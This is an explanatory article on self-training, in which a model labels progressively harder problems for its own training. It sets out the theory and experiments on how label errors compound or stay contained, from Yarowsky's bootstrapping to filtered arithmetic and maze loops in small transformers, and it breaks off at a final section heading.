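# How errors spread or stay contained when a model labels progressively harder problems for its own training

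## How a model comes to label harder problems for itself, and how errors enter

Self-training means training a machine-learning model partly on its own answers. A developer trains the model on problems with known answers, has it answer new problems, and adds some of those answers to the training data for the next version. The answer attached to a training problem is its *label*, so an answer that the model produces and later trains on is a *self-generated label* (often called a *pseudo-label*). Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest methods for learning from a mix of labelled and unlabelled data.

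In one version of self-training, the problems get harder each round. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to ten digits often gets most eleven-digit sums right as well. If its eleven-digit answers are accurate enough to train on, the next model may manage twelve digits, and the one after that thirteen, without anyone supplying answers beyond ten digits. But some of the answers are wrong, and the next model trains on those too. These errors may cause more errors at the next level, or they may stay rare.

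### The loop

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, set the procedure out in a general form. It needs a *difficulty level*, a number that orders problems from easy to hard, such as the digits in a sum or the steps on a path through a maze. Then it runs like this:

1. Developers collect a seed set of problems with trusted labels, up to some difficulty level, and train a first model on it.
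2. They raise the difficulty a little and draw new problems from the new band.
3. The current model answers these problems. Its answers are the self-generated labels, and nobody looks up the true ones.
4. A *filter*, meaning any rule that works without the true answers, decides which labels to keep.
5. The model trains again, on the seed set plus everything kept so far, and the procedure returns to step 2.

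Steps 2 to 5 make up one *round*. In one of Lee and colleagues' addition experiments, the seed set held 2 million sums, and each round added 50,000 sums that were one digit longer. During retraining, half of the examples came from the newest batch. The training data always included the seed set, so the model kept training on answers known to be correct, though only for easy problems.

A model can learn from its own answers when the problems get progressively harder. Practice on eleven-digit sums, even with imperfect labels, can enable it to solve twelve-digit ones. But it may well learn nothing from a fixed pool of problems. Amini and colleagues note that if a classifier labels the whole pool at once and retrains, it performs just as it did before.

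### Why it matters for oversight

People can label easy problems reliably, but often can't do the same for hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. Expert labels also cost more. *Scalable oversight* is the general problem of giving a model a good training signal when it is hard to tell whether its outputs are correct. A loop that starts from clean labels on easy problems is useful here if it produces fewer wrong labels on hard problems than people do.

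Some evidence suggests that models can manage a single step from easy to hard problems. Hase and colleagues gave language models only easy examples and tested them on hard questions. The models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as they would have with hard examples. The researchers suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model learned in earlier training, and they saw signs that the effect weakens when the gap in difficulty is large. The models did not train on their own answers, so the study does not test what happens when a model repeats the step using its own labels.

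Repeated self-labeling is worrying because the supervisor in each round is the previous version of the same model, which is weakest on the problems it has just begun to label. A supervisor that does well on easy examples and badly on hard ones makes systematic errors, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that a stronger model can learn to copy such errors.

### Early bootstrapping

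In the 1990s and 2000s, computational linguists found that training a program on its own labels, which they called *bootstrapping*, could work well but could also spread errors. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes a program that tells apart the senses of words such as "plant" (a living thing or a factory). Yarowsky started with 7,538 occurrences of "plant" and labelled those near "life" as the living thing and those near "manufacturing" as the factory, which covered 2% of them. A classifier trained on this 2% learned further cues, such as "animal" and "equipment", then labelled the occurrences it was most confident about and was trained again. If its confidence in a label later fell below a threshold, the program withdrew the label. The best version averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve words, against 96.1% for a classifier trained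 on hand-made labels, though the bootstrapped version also used the fact that a word rarely changes sense within a document. Yarowsky found that the program corrected most of its early mistakes, but he warned that it could become stuck associating a strong cue with the wrong sense.

Growing word lists proved harder. A program starts with a few members of a category, finds phrases that contain them, and uses those phrases to find more members. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names that picks up "Iris" and "Rose" and then starts adding other flowers. This is called *semantic drift*. *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran) explored an early remedy, growing several mutually exclusive lists at the same time so that each constrained the others.

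McIntosh and Curran measured drift in term lists for ten biomedical categories. On average, 90.3% of the first 200 terms on each list belonged there, compared with 62.0% of terms 801 to 1,000. They then tested a filter that rejected a candidate if it resembled the latest additions much more than the early ones. Applied while the lists were growing, the filter raised the share of correct terms among terms 801 to 1,000 to 79.3%. Applied to the finished lists, it left that share at 62.1%, because stray terms had already brought in phrases that brought in more stray terms. A filter therefore has to act before the next round of training.

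### How errors grow from level to level

The *label error rate* at level *k*, written *e*ₖ, is the share of training labels at that level that are wrong. We assume for now that there is no filter.

In the mildest plausible case, the model passes on the errors it inherited and adds one percentage point of new ones because the problems are harder:

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ + 0.01

If the seed set has no errors, 30% of labels are wrong after 30 levels. The exact figure is 26% if new errors can only replace answers that would have been right. This decline is slow enough that a developer could stop in time.

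In a worse case wrong labels cause further wrong labels, and the rate doubles:

*e*ₖ₊₁ = 2*e*ₖ

An error rate that starts at 1% and doubles at each level goes to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64%, passing one half after six levels. The doubling is hard to spot early because a rate that starts at 1% and adds one point per level is also 2% after one level, and is 3% rather than 4% after two. Good results in the first two rounds are therefore weak evidence about the tenth.

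Both rules are special cases of *e*ₖ₊₁ = *r* · *e*ₖ + *c*, where *c* is the rate of fresh errors and *r* is the number of errors at the next level that each inherited error causes. If *r* is below 1, the error rate settles at *c*/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 and one point of fresh error per level, it settles at 2%. An *r* below 1 is possible when wrong labels are few and scattered, so that the model learns the rule from the correct majority and treats the rest as exceptions. If *r* stays above 1, the loop ends in what Lee and colleagues call an *error avalanche*. In a real loop *r* won't be constant, since a model that learns well despite 2% bad labels may not do so with 20%, but it still matters whether *r* is above or below 1.

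### What a filter does to the error rate

Suppose a share *p* of the model's raw answers is wrong. The filter accepts a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. Out of all answers, a share (1 − *p*)*a* is then correct and accepted, and a share *pb* is wrong and accepted. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted label is correct:

odds after filtering = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *a*/*b*

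The first factor is the odds before filtering, so the filter multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*.

If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a filter that keeps 90% of the correct answers (*a* = 0.9) and 10% of the wrong ones (*b* = 0.1) leaves 720 correct and 20 wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 2.7%, and the odds that a label is correct rise from 4:1 to 36:1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the filter keeps 720 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, and the error rate stays at 20%. It also stays at 20% if both are 0.1, even though the filter then rejects 90% of the answers. A filter lowers the error rate only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

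When errors are rare, a filter with *a*/*b* = 9 cuts the label error rate to about a ninth of the raw rate. An error rate that would otherwise double at each level is instead multiplied by about 2/9, so errors die out. More generally, errors stay contained as long as *r* × *b*/*a* is below 1.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analysed such filters for an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data. It proved that a model trained only on accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if the raw error rate is below 1/(1 + *b*/*a*), and always wrong if it is above. At this threshold, half of the accepted labels are wrong. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is a surprisingly lenient 90%. That figure is not a safe guide in practice, because the theorem covers one round on one distribution of problems, while the loop has finite data and passes its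 leftover errors to a harder level.

In the same paper, a model's own probabilities did not help select accurate answers. Feng and colleagues trained the model to compute eigenvalues, a standard quantity in linear algebra, and had it propose 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, slightly worse than the 20.2% it scored with a single attempt.

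The formula uses averages for *a* and *b*, so it doesn't account for differences between types of error. If the filter catches most wrong answers but always accepts one type, such as a *self-consistent error* that the model repeats in nearly every sample, that type gets through in every round.

### Other ways for progress to end

A loop can also stall when almost all its labels are correct but their *coverage*, the range of problem and answer types among the accepted labels, is too narrow. For example, if a filter accepts correct sums only when they involve no long chains of carries, every label is right but the next model never practises them. Yarowsky's results include a probable case. For the word "sake" (a benefit or a drink), two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, below the 82.8% that comes from always guessing the more common sense. Seeds taken from dictionary definitions gave 95.8%. Yarowsky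 attributes weak results with two seeds to the inability of single words to represent a complex sense.

The size of the step in difficulty also matters. If the new problems are far too hard, hardly any raw answers are correct, so the filter has few correct labels to keep. Suppose 1% of 1,000 answers are correct. The filter from the example above keeps 9 correct labels and 99 wrong ones, so 92% of the training labels are wrong. A perfect filter with the same *a* would keep only the 9 correct ones, which would do no harm but teach the model little. Lee and colleagues had this problem with multiplication. After training on numbers of up to five digits, their model did poorly when both factors grew to six digits at once, so they lengthened one factor at a time.

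Increasing difficulty in small steps requires a sound way to measure it, and there may not be one outside arithmetic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that chess puzzle ratings reflect difficulty for people, and that a puzzle people find easy can be hard for a model, or the reverse.

These failures need different fixes. Wrong labels need a better filter, poor coverage needs more varied problems or seeds, and a step in difficulty that is too large needs an intermediate level. Raising the filter's threshold for all three can make coverage worse.

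### The kinds of check

The checks commonly used to get a large *a*/*b* differ mainly in how much they depend on the model being trained.

| Check | What it keeps | How a wrong label can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | Answers not much shorter than the longest in the batch | Right length, wrong content |
| Confidence threshold | Answers to which the model assigns high probability | The model is confident and wrong |
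| Majority vote | The answer on which most samples, or most separately trained models, agree | The voters share a mistake |
| Learned verifier | Answers that a trained model judges to be correct | The verifier errs |
| Final-answer match | Reasoning that ends in the known answer | Faulty reasoning reaches the right answer |
| Exact verifier | Answers that pass a mechanical check, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game | None can, for the question as stated |

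Final-answer match requires someone to already know the answer, so the model generates only the reasoning, and the match is not strictly a filter. Two other techniques improve labels before any filtering. One builds the answer to a hard problem from answers to easier parts, and the other uses extra computation to search for a better answer than the model would give immediately.

Checks near the top of the table are easy to run and need no outside help, but the lack of outside help is also their weakness. For example, a low confidence threshold admits wrong labels, while a very high one, as Amini and colleagues explain, relies heavily on a confidence measure that a small seed set may have biased, and the best setting can change from round to round. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of recent methods by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), concludes more generally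 that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors and to exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't always help. When Feng and colleagues selected news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, selection by the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself.

An exact verifier sets *b* to zero, so no wrong labels remain, whatever the raw error rate. But the verifier must be exact for the problem as stated. Lee and colleagues' mazes contain no closed loops, so a path is the shortest one if every move is legal, it ends at the goal, and it visits no place twice. The verifier in their experiments tested only the moves and the end point. That is enough for "find a path" but not for "find the shortest path", because the verifier would accept a path that goes into a dead end and back.

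## A classifier that labels its way along gradually shifting data

Mathematicians can bound how much errors grow in a simple version of the loop, where a classifier sorts items into two classes as the items slowly change. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed *gradual self-training* in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. A developer first trains a classifier on labelled data, the *source*. The classifier labels a batch of data that has shifted slightly, the developer trains a new classifier on those labels, and the process repeats until the last batch, the *target*. Distance from the source takes the place of difficulty, and the developer adds no trusted labels after the start.

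One dataset, Portraits, contains photographs of American high school seniors, which the classifier sorts by gender. After training on photographs from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973.

### How much damage one shift can do

The main theorem covers linear classifiers, which compute a score for each example and predict the class from its sign. It makes four assumptions:

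- **Separation.** At every stage, some linear classifier gets nearly all examples right with room to spare. It can be a different classifier each time.
- **Small shifts.** No example moves further than a distance *ρ* in one shift, and *ρ* is less than 1/*R*, the margin that training tries to leave between the examples and the boundary. *R* is the cap on the size of the classifier's weights.
- **No label shift.** The share of examples in each class stays the same.
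- **Bounded data.** Examples are not too far from the origin on average.

Kumar and colleagues measure mistakes with the *ramp loss*. An example on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss of 1, an example on the right side with the full margin has a loss of 0, and the loss falls steadily in between. The average loss is therefore never lower than the error rate. They prove that after one shift and one refit, with high probability,

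new loss ≤ 2/(1 − *ρR*) × old loss + *α*\* + sampling error

Here *α*\* is the loss of the best linear classifier on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks as the batch grows.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose that *ρR* is 0.5, so a shift can use up half the margin. An example can then cross the boundary only if it had less than half the margin before the shift, and so a loss of at least 0.5. If the average loss was 1%, at most 2% of examples had a loss that high, and at most 2% of the new labels are wrong. Even the best classifier doesn't match these wrong labels, so the fitted one may have a loss of 2% on the labels it trains on. If it also reproduces the wrong labels, its loss on the true labels can be another 2% higher. The total is 4%, plus *α*\* and the sampling error.

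This factor corresponds to *r* in the earlier recursion, and it is at least 2 however small the shift. With *ρR* = 0.5 it is 4, so a bound of 1% grows to 4%, 16% and then 64% over three shifts, by which point it is useless. It is still better than no bound. Kumar and colleagues give a case in which a perfect source classifier gets every example wrong after two shifts, and self-training directly on the target does not correct any of them. Gradual self-training keeps the loss at zero if the classifier starts with zero loss, the classes stay perfectly separable and unlabelled data is unlimited.

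### A case in which errors really do double

An upper bound can be too pessimistic, but Kumar and colleagues show that exponential growth can occur. For any initial loss *α*₀ up to 25%, some sequence of 2*T* shifts meets all four assumptions and ends with a loss of at least

min(0.5, ½ · 2^*T* · *α*₀)

From 1%, *T* = 7 gives ½ × 128 × 1% = 64%, so the loss reaches the 50% ceiling after 14 shifts.

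The construction places all the data on a line, with the classifier's boundary at 0. Half the examples are negative and sit far to the left, where the classifier always labels them correctly. The positive examples start at 1, except for a few (1% of all the data) that start on the wrong side of the boundary. In each pair of shifts, the first moves a batch of positives from 1 to about halfway to the boundary, and the second moves that batch across it. The first batch is 0.5% of the data, and later batches double in size until few positives remain. After each pair of shifts, the error rate is 1.5%, 2.5%, 4.5%, 8.5%, 16.5%, 32.5% and finally 50%.

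A boundary at −5 would classify every example correctly throughout. But the boundary doesn't move there, because the examples that have already crossed it now have negative labels. These examples outnumber the batch at the halfway stop, so moving the boundary away from that batch would raise the total loss. The boundary stays at 0 until almost the end, and refitting doesn't help as the data moves past it.

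The published proof needs a small correction. It puts the mislabelled examples at −0.1 and the halfway stop at 0.5. When the first batch is at its halfway stop, a boundary at −0.5 fits the self-generated labels better than one at 0 (a loss of *α*₀ against 1.15*α*₀) and would correct every error. Moving the mislabelled examples to −0.495 and the halfway stop to 0.495 makes 0 the best fit again, and the figures above then hold.

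This example depends on the data shifting. Kumar and colleagues prove that without any shift, the loss after *T* rounds is at most (*T* + 1)*α*₀, so a loss that starts at 1% can reach at most 15% after 14 rounds. The examples near the boundary limit how much loss each refit can add, and refitting doesn't raise that limit. But a shift keeps bringing new examples to the boundary. In a loop over difficulty levels, a supply of new problems that the model can only just solve plays the same role.

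On other kinds of data, the classifier can recover completely. Kumar and colleagues consider classes that form round Gaussian clouds, which stay well apart and move slowly, with unlimited unlabelled data. They prove that a classifier that starts close to the best one becomes exactly the best one after each shift, because the shape of the data shows where the boundary belongs. They assume, without proving it, that training finds the best fit near the previous classifier.

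### What happened in experiments

Kumar and colleagues also tested small neural networks on Portraits and on handwritten digits. The digits began at rotations of 0 to 5 degrees and ended at 55 to 60 degrees, and the networks labelled them in batches of 2,000. Average accuracy on the target over five runs was:

| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
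| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images, pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method used the same unlabelled images as gradual self-training, so most of the gain on the digits came from using them in order. Nothing like the worst case occurred on this sequence. But when the researchers extended the intermediate Portraits images from 14,000 to 20,000 and tested on later photographs, gradual self-training reached only 60.6% accuracy on the two-class task, compared with 56.5% for self-training directly on the later photographs.

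The networks also used a weak filter that dropped the 10% of images with the least confident predictions in each batch. Without it, accuracy fell to 80.3% on the digits and 81.7% on Portraits. The filter helped, but it doesn't explain most of the gain on the digits.

*Regularisation*, meaning limits on how a model can fit its data, had a larger effect. In a separate comparison on the digits, gradual self-training scored 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it. Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from memorising a small dataset, so it becomes less useful as the dataset grows. It has a different purpose here, because a classifier's predictions already match the labels it has just produced. Without a cap on its weights, the classifier can reduce its loss to zero by scaling up its scores while leaving every prediction the same. A cap forces it to find a boundary farther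 from the examples on both sides. With 20,000 images per stage, the network still scored 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it.

Hard labels matter for a similar reason. If the classifier labels an image "70% likely to be a 4" and trains on that probability, its output already matches the label. Rounding the label to "4" leaves an error for training to reduce. With probabilities as labels, accuracy on the digits was 44.1%. Both measures risk reinforcing wrong guesses, but without them the classifier barely adapts.

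The kind of gradual change matters too. In another experiment, the researchers left every digit image at either the starting or the final rotation and slowly raised the share at the final one. Gradual self-training then scored 33.5%, about the same as training on the target directly. Each batch as a whole resembled the previous one, but no image had a rotation between the two. By analogy, slowly mixing more twenty-digit sums into a set of ten-digit ones differs from moving to eleven-digit sums.

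Accuracy on these benchmarks has since risen. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on Portraits with a method that models the shift as a continuous path.

### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Exponential growth in the bound fits badly with the finding that a fairly large number of small steps often works well. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps:

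final error ≤ *ε*₀ + O(*T*Δ + *T*/√*n*) + Õ(1/√(*nT*))

Here *ε*₀ is the source error, Δ is the average size of a shift and *n* is the number of unlabelled examples per step. O and Õ hide constants, and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. The source error now appears once, with no multiplier.

The results differ partly because the two papers measure shift differently. Kumar and colleagues limit the largest movement of any example, while Wang and colleagues can use the average movement. In the doubling construction, no example moves very far, but the share of examples that move doubles, so the average movement doubles too. The additive bound includes this growth in *T*Δ, so the two results don't conflict. Wang and colleagues also replace the ramp loss with a broad family of losses that change smoothly with the prediction.

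A more important change is that their proof assumes the new classifier gives exactly the same answers as the old one on the new classifier's training examples. Refitting then adds only sampling error, and the factor of 2 disappears. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025) proves a similar bound for graph data and states such a condition explicitly. Each refit may change the predictions by at most *δ*, and the bound grows by an amount proportional to *δ* at every step.

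Under this assumption, a classifier that never updates also has a final error of at most *ε*₀ + O(*T*Δ), by the same argument about moving data. The additive bound therefore limits the damage from self-training, but it can't show that self-training is better than leaving the source classifier alone.

The error bound helps explain why the number of steps, *T*, matters. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two opposing effects in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*: more steps accumulate more error from self-generated labels, but they also give the learner more data in total. If the source and target are fixed and the steps follow the shortest path between them, *T*Δ stays constant, while *T*/√*n* rises with the number of steps and 1/√(*nT*) falls. If these last two terms have hidden constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, the best number of steps is about (*c*₂/2*c*₁)^(2/3). That can be a moderate number only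 if *c*₂ is considerably larger than *c*₁, so the formula can't be used to choose the number of steps in practice. Better evidence comes from experiments on four datasets, where Wang and colleagues found that target error first fell and then rose as they added steps.

If there are too few steps, each shift is larger than the margin and the classifier mislabels many examples at once. Small errors from each refit accumulate if there are too many steps.

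### When training removes wrong labels

Neither bound explains how a new classifier could be more accurate than the labels it trained on. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, identify a property of the data that makes this possible. Two examples are *neighbours* if small changes that should not affect the class, such as slight alterations to an image, can make them identical. The data satisfies *expansion* with factor *c* if every sufficiently small group of examples within a class has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large as the group.

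Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, 100 of them with wrong labels, and *c* is 6. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled group contains at least 600 examples, so at least 500 of them have correct labels. The developer trains a classifier to match the labels and to give neighbours the same answer. To keep all 100 wrong labels, the classifier would have to either give some neighbours different answers or contradict at least 500 correct labels. Giving up the wrong labels incurs a smaller training penalty because it contradicts only those 100 labels.

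Wei and colleagues prove that if the classifier finds the best trade-off between the two aims,

new error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × label error rate + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *μ*

where *μ* is the share of examples that a permitted change could push across a class boundary. The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the labels in any class are wrong and that *c* is above 3. (If the worst class has a share *ā* of wrong labels, the *c* in the formula can't exceed 1/*ā*.) With *c* = 6, *μ* = 0 and 10% wrong labels, the new error is at most 4%.

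The multiplier is now below 1, so errors can shrink from round to round. Suppose each step up in difficulty adds 5 percentage points of wrong labels before training, and training then removes 60% of all wrong labels. The error rate settles at about 3.3%, because (3.3 + 5) × 0.4 is about 3.3. This works only if expansion holds at every new level.

A step up in difficulty can break the condition if it is too large, because more than a third of the labels in some class may then be wrong, even when the average looks acceptable. A new level may also contain a type of problem that has no neighbours among the others. If the model gets that whole type wrong, there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh the wrong ones. The systematic error then survives, whereas the same number of scattered errors would disappear. Wei and colleagues checked the condition for images by searching the output of an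 image generator, and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. This is encouraging for image recognition, but it doesn't establish expansion for other tasks.

The third way is for *μ* to become large, so that neighbours often need different answers. In arithmetic, changing one digit of a sum changes the result, so a model can't simply correct its answer to one sum using its answers to sums that look similar. Useful neighbours would have to come from changes that preserve the answer, such as swapping the two numbers.

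*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) combines expansion with gradual shifts. It trains each classifier against the worst case within a limited set of possible distributions, and its theorems rule out error propagation for certain Gaussian and expanding data. The guarantee again depends on every new batch meeting a condition that a developer can't easily check without true labels.

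## Small transformers that teach themselves longer sums and larger mazes

In arithmetic, researchers can run the loop without the true answers, then compute them afterwards and count the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues did this with small *transformers* (14 million parameters), the type of neural network behind today's language models. Except in one experiment with pretrained models, the parameters started at random values, so the models learned all their arithmetic from the labelled problems.

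Many transformers receive a signal that marks each character's position, and a model trained only on short sums never sees the signals for later positions. These models received no position signals, so longer sums did not introduce unfamiliar ones.

In the reverse addition experiment, each round consisted of 1,500 training steps, with 1,024 examples per step. Half of these examples came from the newest 50,000 labels, so each new label, right or wrong, appeared about 15 times. The seed set supplied the other half in the first round, but its share fell as older self-generated batches accumulated. If the researchers drew evenly from all the older examples, the seed set supplied only about a sixth of the training examples by the time the sums had 100 digits.

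The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Trusted labels up to | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 16 digits | Near-perfect up to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Works beyond 120 characters | Not needed |
| Forward addition | 10 digits | Collapses after a few rounds | Above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5-by-5 digits | 13.7% on 6-by-6 after 7 rounds | Near-perfect up to 9-by-9 after 31 rounds |
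| Mazes with longer routes | 9 moves | Collapses | Continues to 30 moves |
| Mazes with more locations | 30 locations | Declines gradually | Labels stay above 99.7% correct |

### Why some tasks need no filter

Reverse addition means writing every number with its last digit first, so that 58 + 67 = 125 becomes 85 + 76 = 521. The model can then add in the same order people do on paper. Each digit of the answer depends on two digits of the problem and a possible carry, however long the sum is. A model that has learned this step from 16-digit sums makes few mistakes at 17 digits, so the next model trains on labels that are almost all correct. Copying a string also repeats one simple step.

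Forward addition, with the digits in their usual order, is harder because the model must write the first digit before it has worked through the carries. Changing the last digit of a problem can change every digit of the answer. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. The longer the sum, the more digits the model has to take into account at once.

### Discarding answers that are too short

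Models often stop too early on problems longer than any in their training. In multiplication, most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had skipped an intermediate step. In reverse addition, short answers made up a growing share of the mistakes from round to round. To remove such answers, a *length filter* finds the longest answer in a batch and discards any shorter by more than a set margin.

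For forward addition, the margin was two digits. Two 20-digit numbers have a sum of 20 or 21 digits, so if the longest answer in the batch has 21 digits, the filter keeps every answer with at least 19. In the filter formula, *a* = 1 because the filter keeps all correct answers, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that are at most two digits shorter than the longest answer. With this filter alone, the model went from 10-digit seed problems to 70-digit sums.

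The filter always passes a wrong sum that has the right number of digits. If the model cuts off every answer in a batch, the filter does not catch the errors, because the longest answer, which it uses for comparison, is also too short. A single answer that is far too long can make the filter discard correct ones.

High average accuracy can also hide errors on rare kinds of sums. Random sums rarely contain long runs of carries, so Lee and colleagues built a separate test with at least 500 sums for each length of run, up to 20 carries in a row. After ten rounds, the reverse-addition model was almost perfect at every length, including runs longer than any in its training data. The forward-addition model's accuracy fell to 80% when a carry ran through the whole sum.

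### Voting among separately trained models

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Before the final answer, the models wrote a *chain of thought*, intermediate steps that gave a partial product for each digit of the second factor, with running totals. The seed set held 5 million products, and the difficulty then rose in very small increments. The models first labelled products of a six-digit and a one-digit number, then of a six-digit and a two-digit number, and so on, taking six rounds to move from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 digits. Even with this schedule, unfiltered training failed.

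Accuracy beyond the seed problems varied widely between models, even when they trained on the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training. Lee and colleagues used this variation to filter out wrong answers. They trained five models, each on its own self-generated labels, and kept an answer only if at least four of the five gave it. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

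The filter formula from the first section converts these figures into a measure of how well the vote separates right from wrong:

- odds of a correct answer before the vote: 0.31/0.69 ≈ 0.45
- odds after the vote: 0.933/0.067 ≈ 13.9
- *a*/*b* ≈ 13.9/0.45 ≈ 31

A correct answer was therefore about 31 times as likely to pass the vote as a wrong one. The vote must also have discarded at least two thirds of the answers. Only 31% of the raw answers were correct, so even if all of those had passed, the accepted answers would have made up about 33% of the total.

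These figures come from models that had trained only on the seed set and had never seen a six-digit factor. Lee and colleagues explain in a footnote that the actual loop produces its 5-by-6 labels only after several rounds on smaller products with a six-digit factor. By then, more than 31% of the raw answers were presumably correct. The comparison shows how much the vote helps, but it doesn't measure the label error rate in the loop.

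Voting works well here because a long product has one correct answer and an enormous number of wrong ones. Two models that make mistakes at different steps will almost never produce the same wrong answer, while models that make no mistakes always agree. Voting stops helping when the models tend to make the same mistake, such as leaving out the same step. A length filter can catch some of those cases, which may be why the two filters together beat voting alone. Voting alone beat the length filter alone.

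The models also have to stay different from one another. When all five trained on one shared set of self-generated labels, they did worse on multiplication problems beyond their training than when each had its own set. It made little difference whether they had started from the same labelled data. The result may not carry over to votes among samples from a single language model, because those samples' mistakes have a common source.

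The gain from voting did not come from having more data. A single model that generated five times as many labels per round, without a vote, did even worse than one that generated the usual number. Voting takes a lot of compute, though, because it requires training five models in every round.

### Mazes and a mechanical check

Mazes allow a direct comparison between voting and a program that checks answers. Each maze has randomly numbered locations, with exactly one route between any two that doesn't double back. The model reads a list of each location's neighbours, in random order, and writes out the route from start to goal. One experiment kept the mazes at 30 locations and added one move to the route each round. The other kept routes at nine moves and added three locations each round. Three models voted, and only unanimous answers became labels.

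Lee and colleagues then replaced the vote with a program that checked whether every move was legal and whether the route ended at the goal. The program can accept a detour into a dead end and back, but it rejects any route that jumps between unconnected locations. Voting did about as well as the program without using the maze's rules. It can do so only when the models make different mistakes. If all three models took the same illegal shortcut, the vote would accept a route that the program would reject.

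Checking only the moves worked much better than checking only the end point. This is probably because the problem states the goal, so a model can easily write the correct end point even when the route is broken.

### How an avalanche starts

Zhang and Parkes (2023) had already described how errors compound in arithmetic in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, and named the problem *error avalanching*. They started a 582-million-parameter language model on sums of one to six digits, then had it label longer ones. In each round, the model solved problems step by step and then trained to give the answers directly. With no check on the labels, performance fell sharply within a few rounds. When they kept only answers that passed several consistency tests, the model reached 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy.

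Lee and colleagues used reverse addition to study the avalanche in more detail. They compared the accuracy of the *n*-digit labels in a round with the accuracy of the resulting model on sums of *n* + 1 digits. In most cases the model was less accurate than the labels, so errors grew from one level to the next. This comparison can't separate inherited errors from new ones that arise because the problems are harder. To isolate the inherited errors, they deliberately added wrong labels.

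They first looked at the mistakes that the models made naturally. Wrong digits were usually off by one, and missing digits were concentrated near the end of the answer. The researchers then corrupted labels in four ways:

- They replaced the answer with a random number of the same length.
- They changed digits among the last three by one, up or down.
- They deleted between one and three of the last three digits.
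- They changed digits by one and then deleted some.

They inserted these errors at various rates after round 5 or round 20 and ran the loop for five more rounds. Accuracy on the next levels collapsed only when the error rate exceeded a certain threshold. The recursion in the first section behaves this way if *r*, the number of new errors each inherited error causes, rises with the error rate and eventually passes 1.

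The models tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. By round 20 they could solve sums several digits longer than those in their training data, so they probably depended less on any single batch.

Training on a model's own mistakes gave worse results than training on randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. After training a model through eight rounds, the researchers replaced some of its 19-digit labels with random numbers. The model still performed well when 80% of those labels were random, because random answers have no pattern to learn and the correct 20% provide the only consistent rule. A model's own mistakes do have a pattern that it can learn. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, in which training removes scattered errors more easily than systematic ones. A developer therefore can't tell from the label error rate alone whether an avalanche will follow.

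The models did not correct wrong labels once they had trained on them. Lee and colleagues collected the 19-digit sums that a model had labelled wrongly and tested later versions of the model on them. Accuracy fell further with each round. The loop keeps every old batch and never relabels it, so the model keeps training on its old mistakes. Yarowsky's program, by contrast, could withdraw a label. Yet models with memorised mistakes often went on to solve longer sums correctly, because they had learned the wrong answers as exceptions that did not spread to other sums.

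The number of different mistakes partly determines whether they remain exceptions. In another experiment, ten models trained on sums of up to 10 digits and each labelled between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. The researchers kept total practice on 11-digit sums constant, so the models saw each sum in a smaller set more often. For models that were less than 98% accurate at 11 digits, a larger set gave worse results at 11 and 12 digits. There was no clear trend for the more accurate models.

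If a model is 95% accurate, 10,000 of its labels contain about 500 mistakes, and 1 million contain about 50,000. A network can memorise 500 mistakes that keep recurring, but 50,000 different examples of the same kind of mistake can teach it a wrong rule. A developer who responds to weak labels by generating more of them may therefore make the problem worse.

### Training on failures, with the true answers

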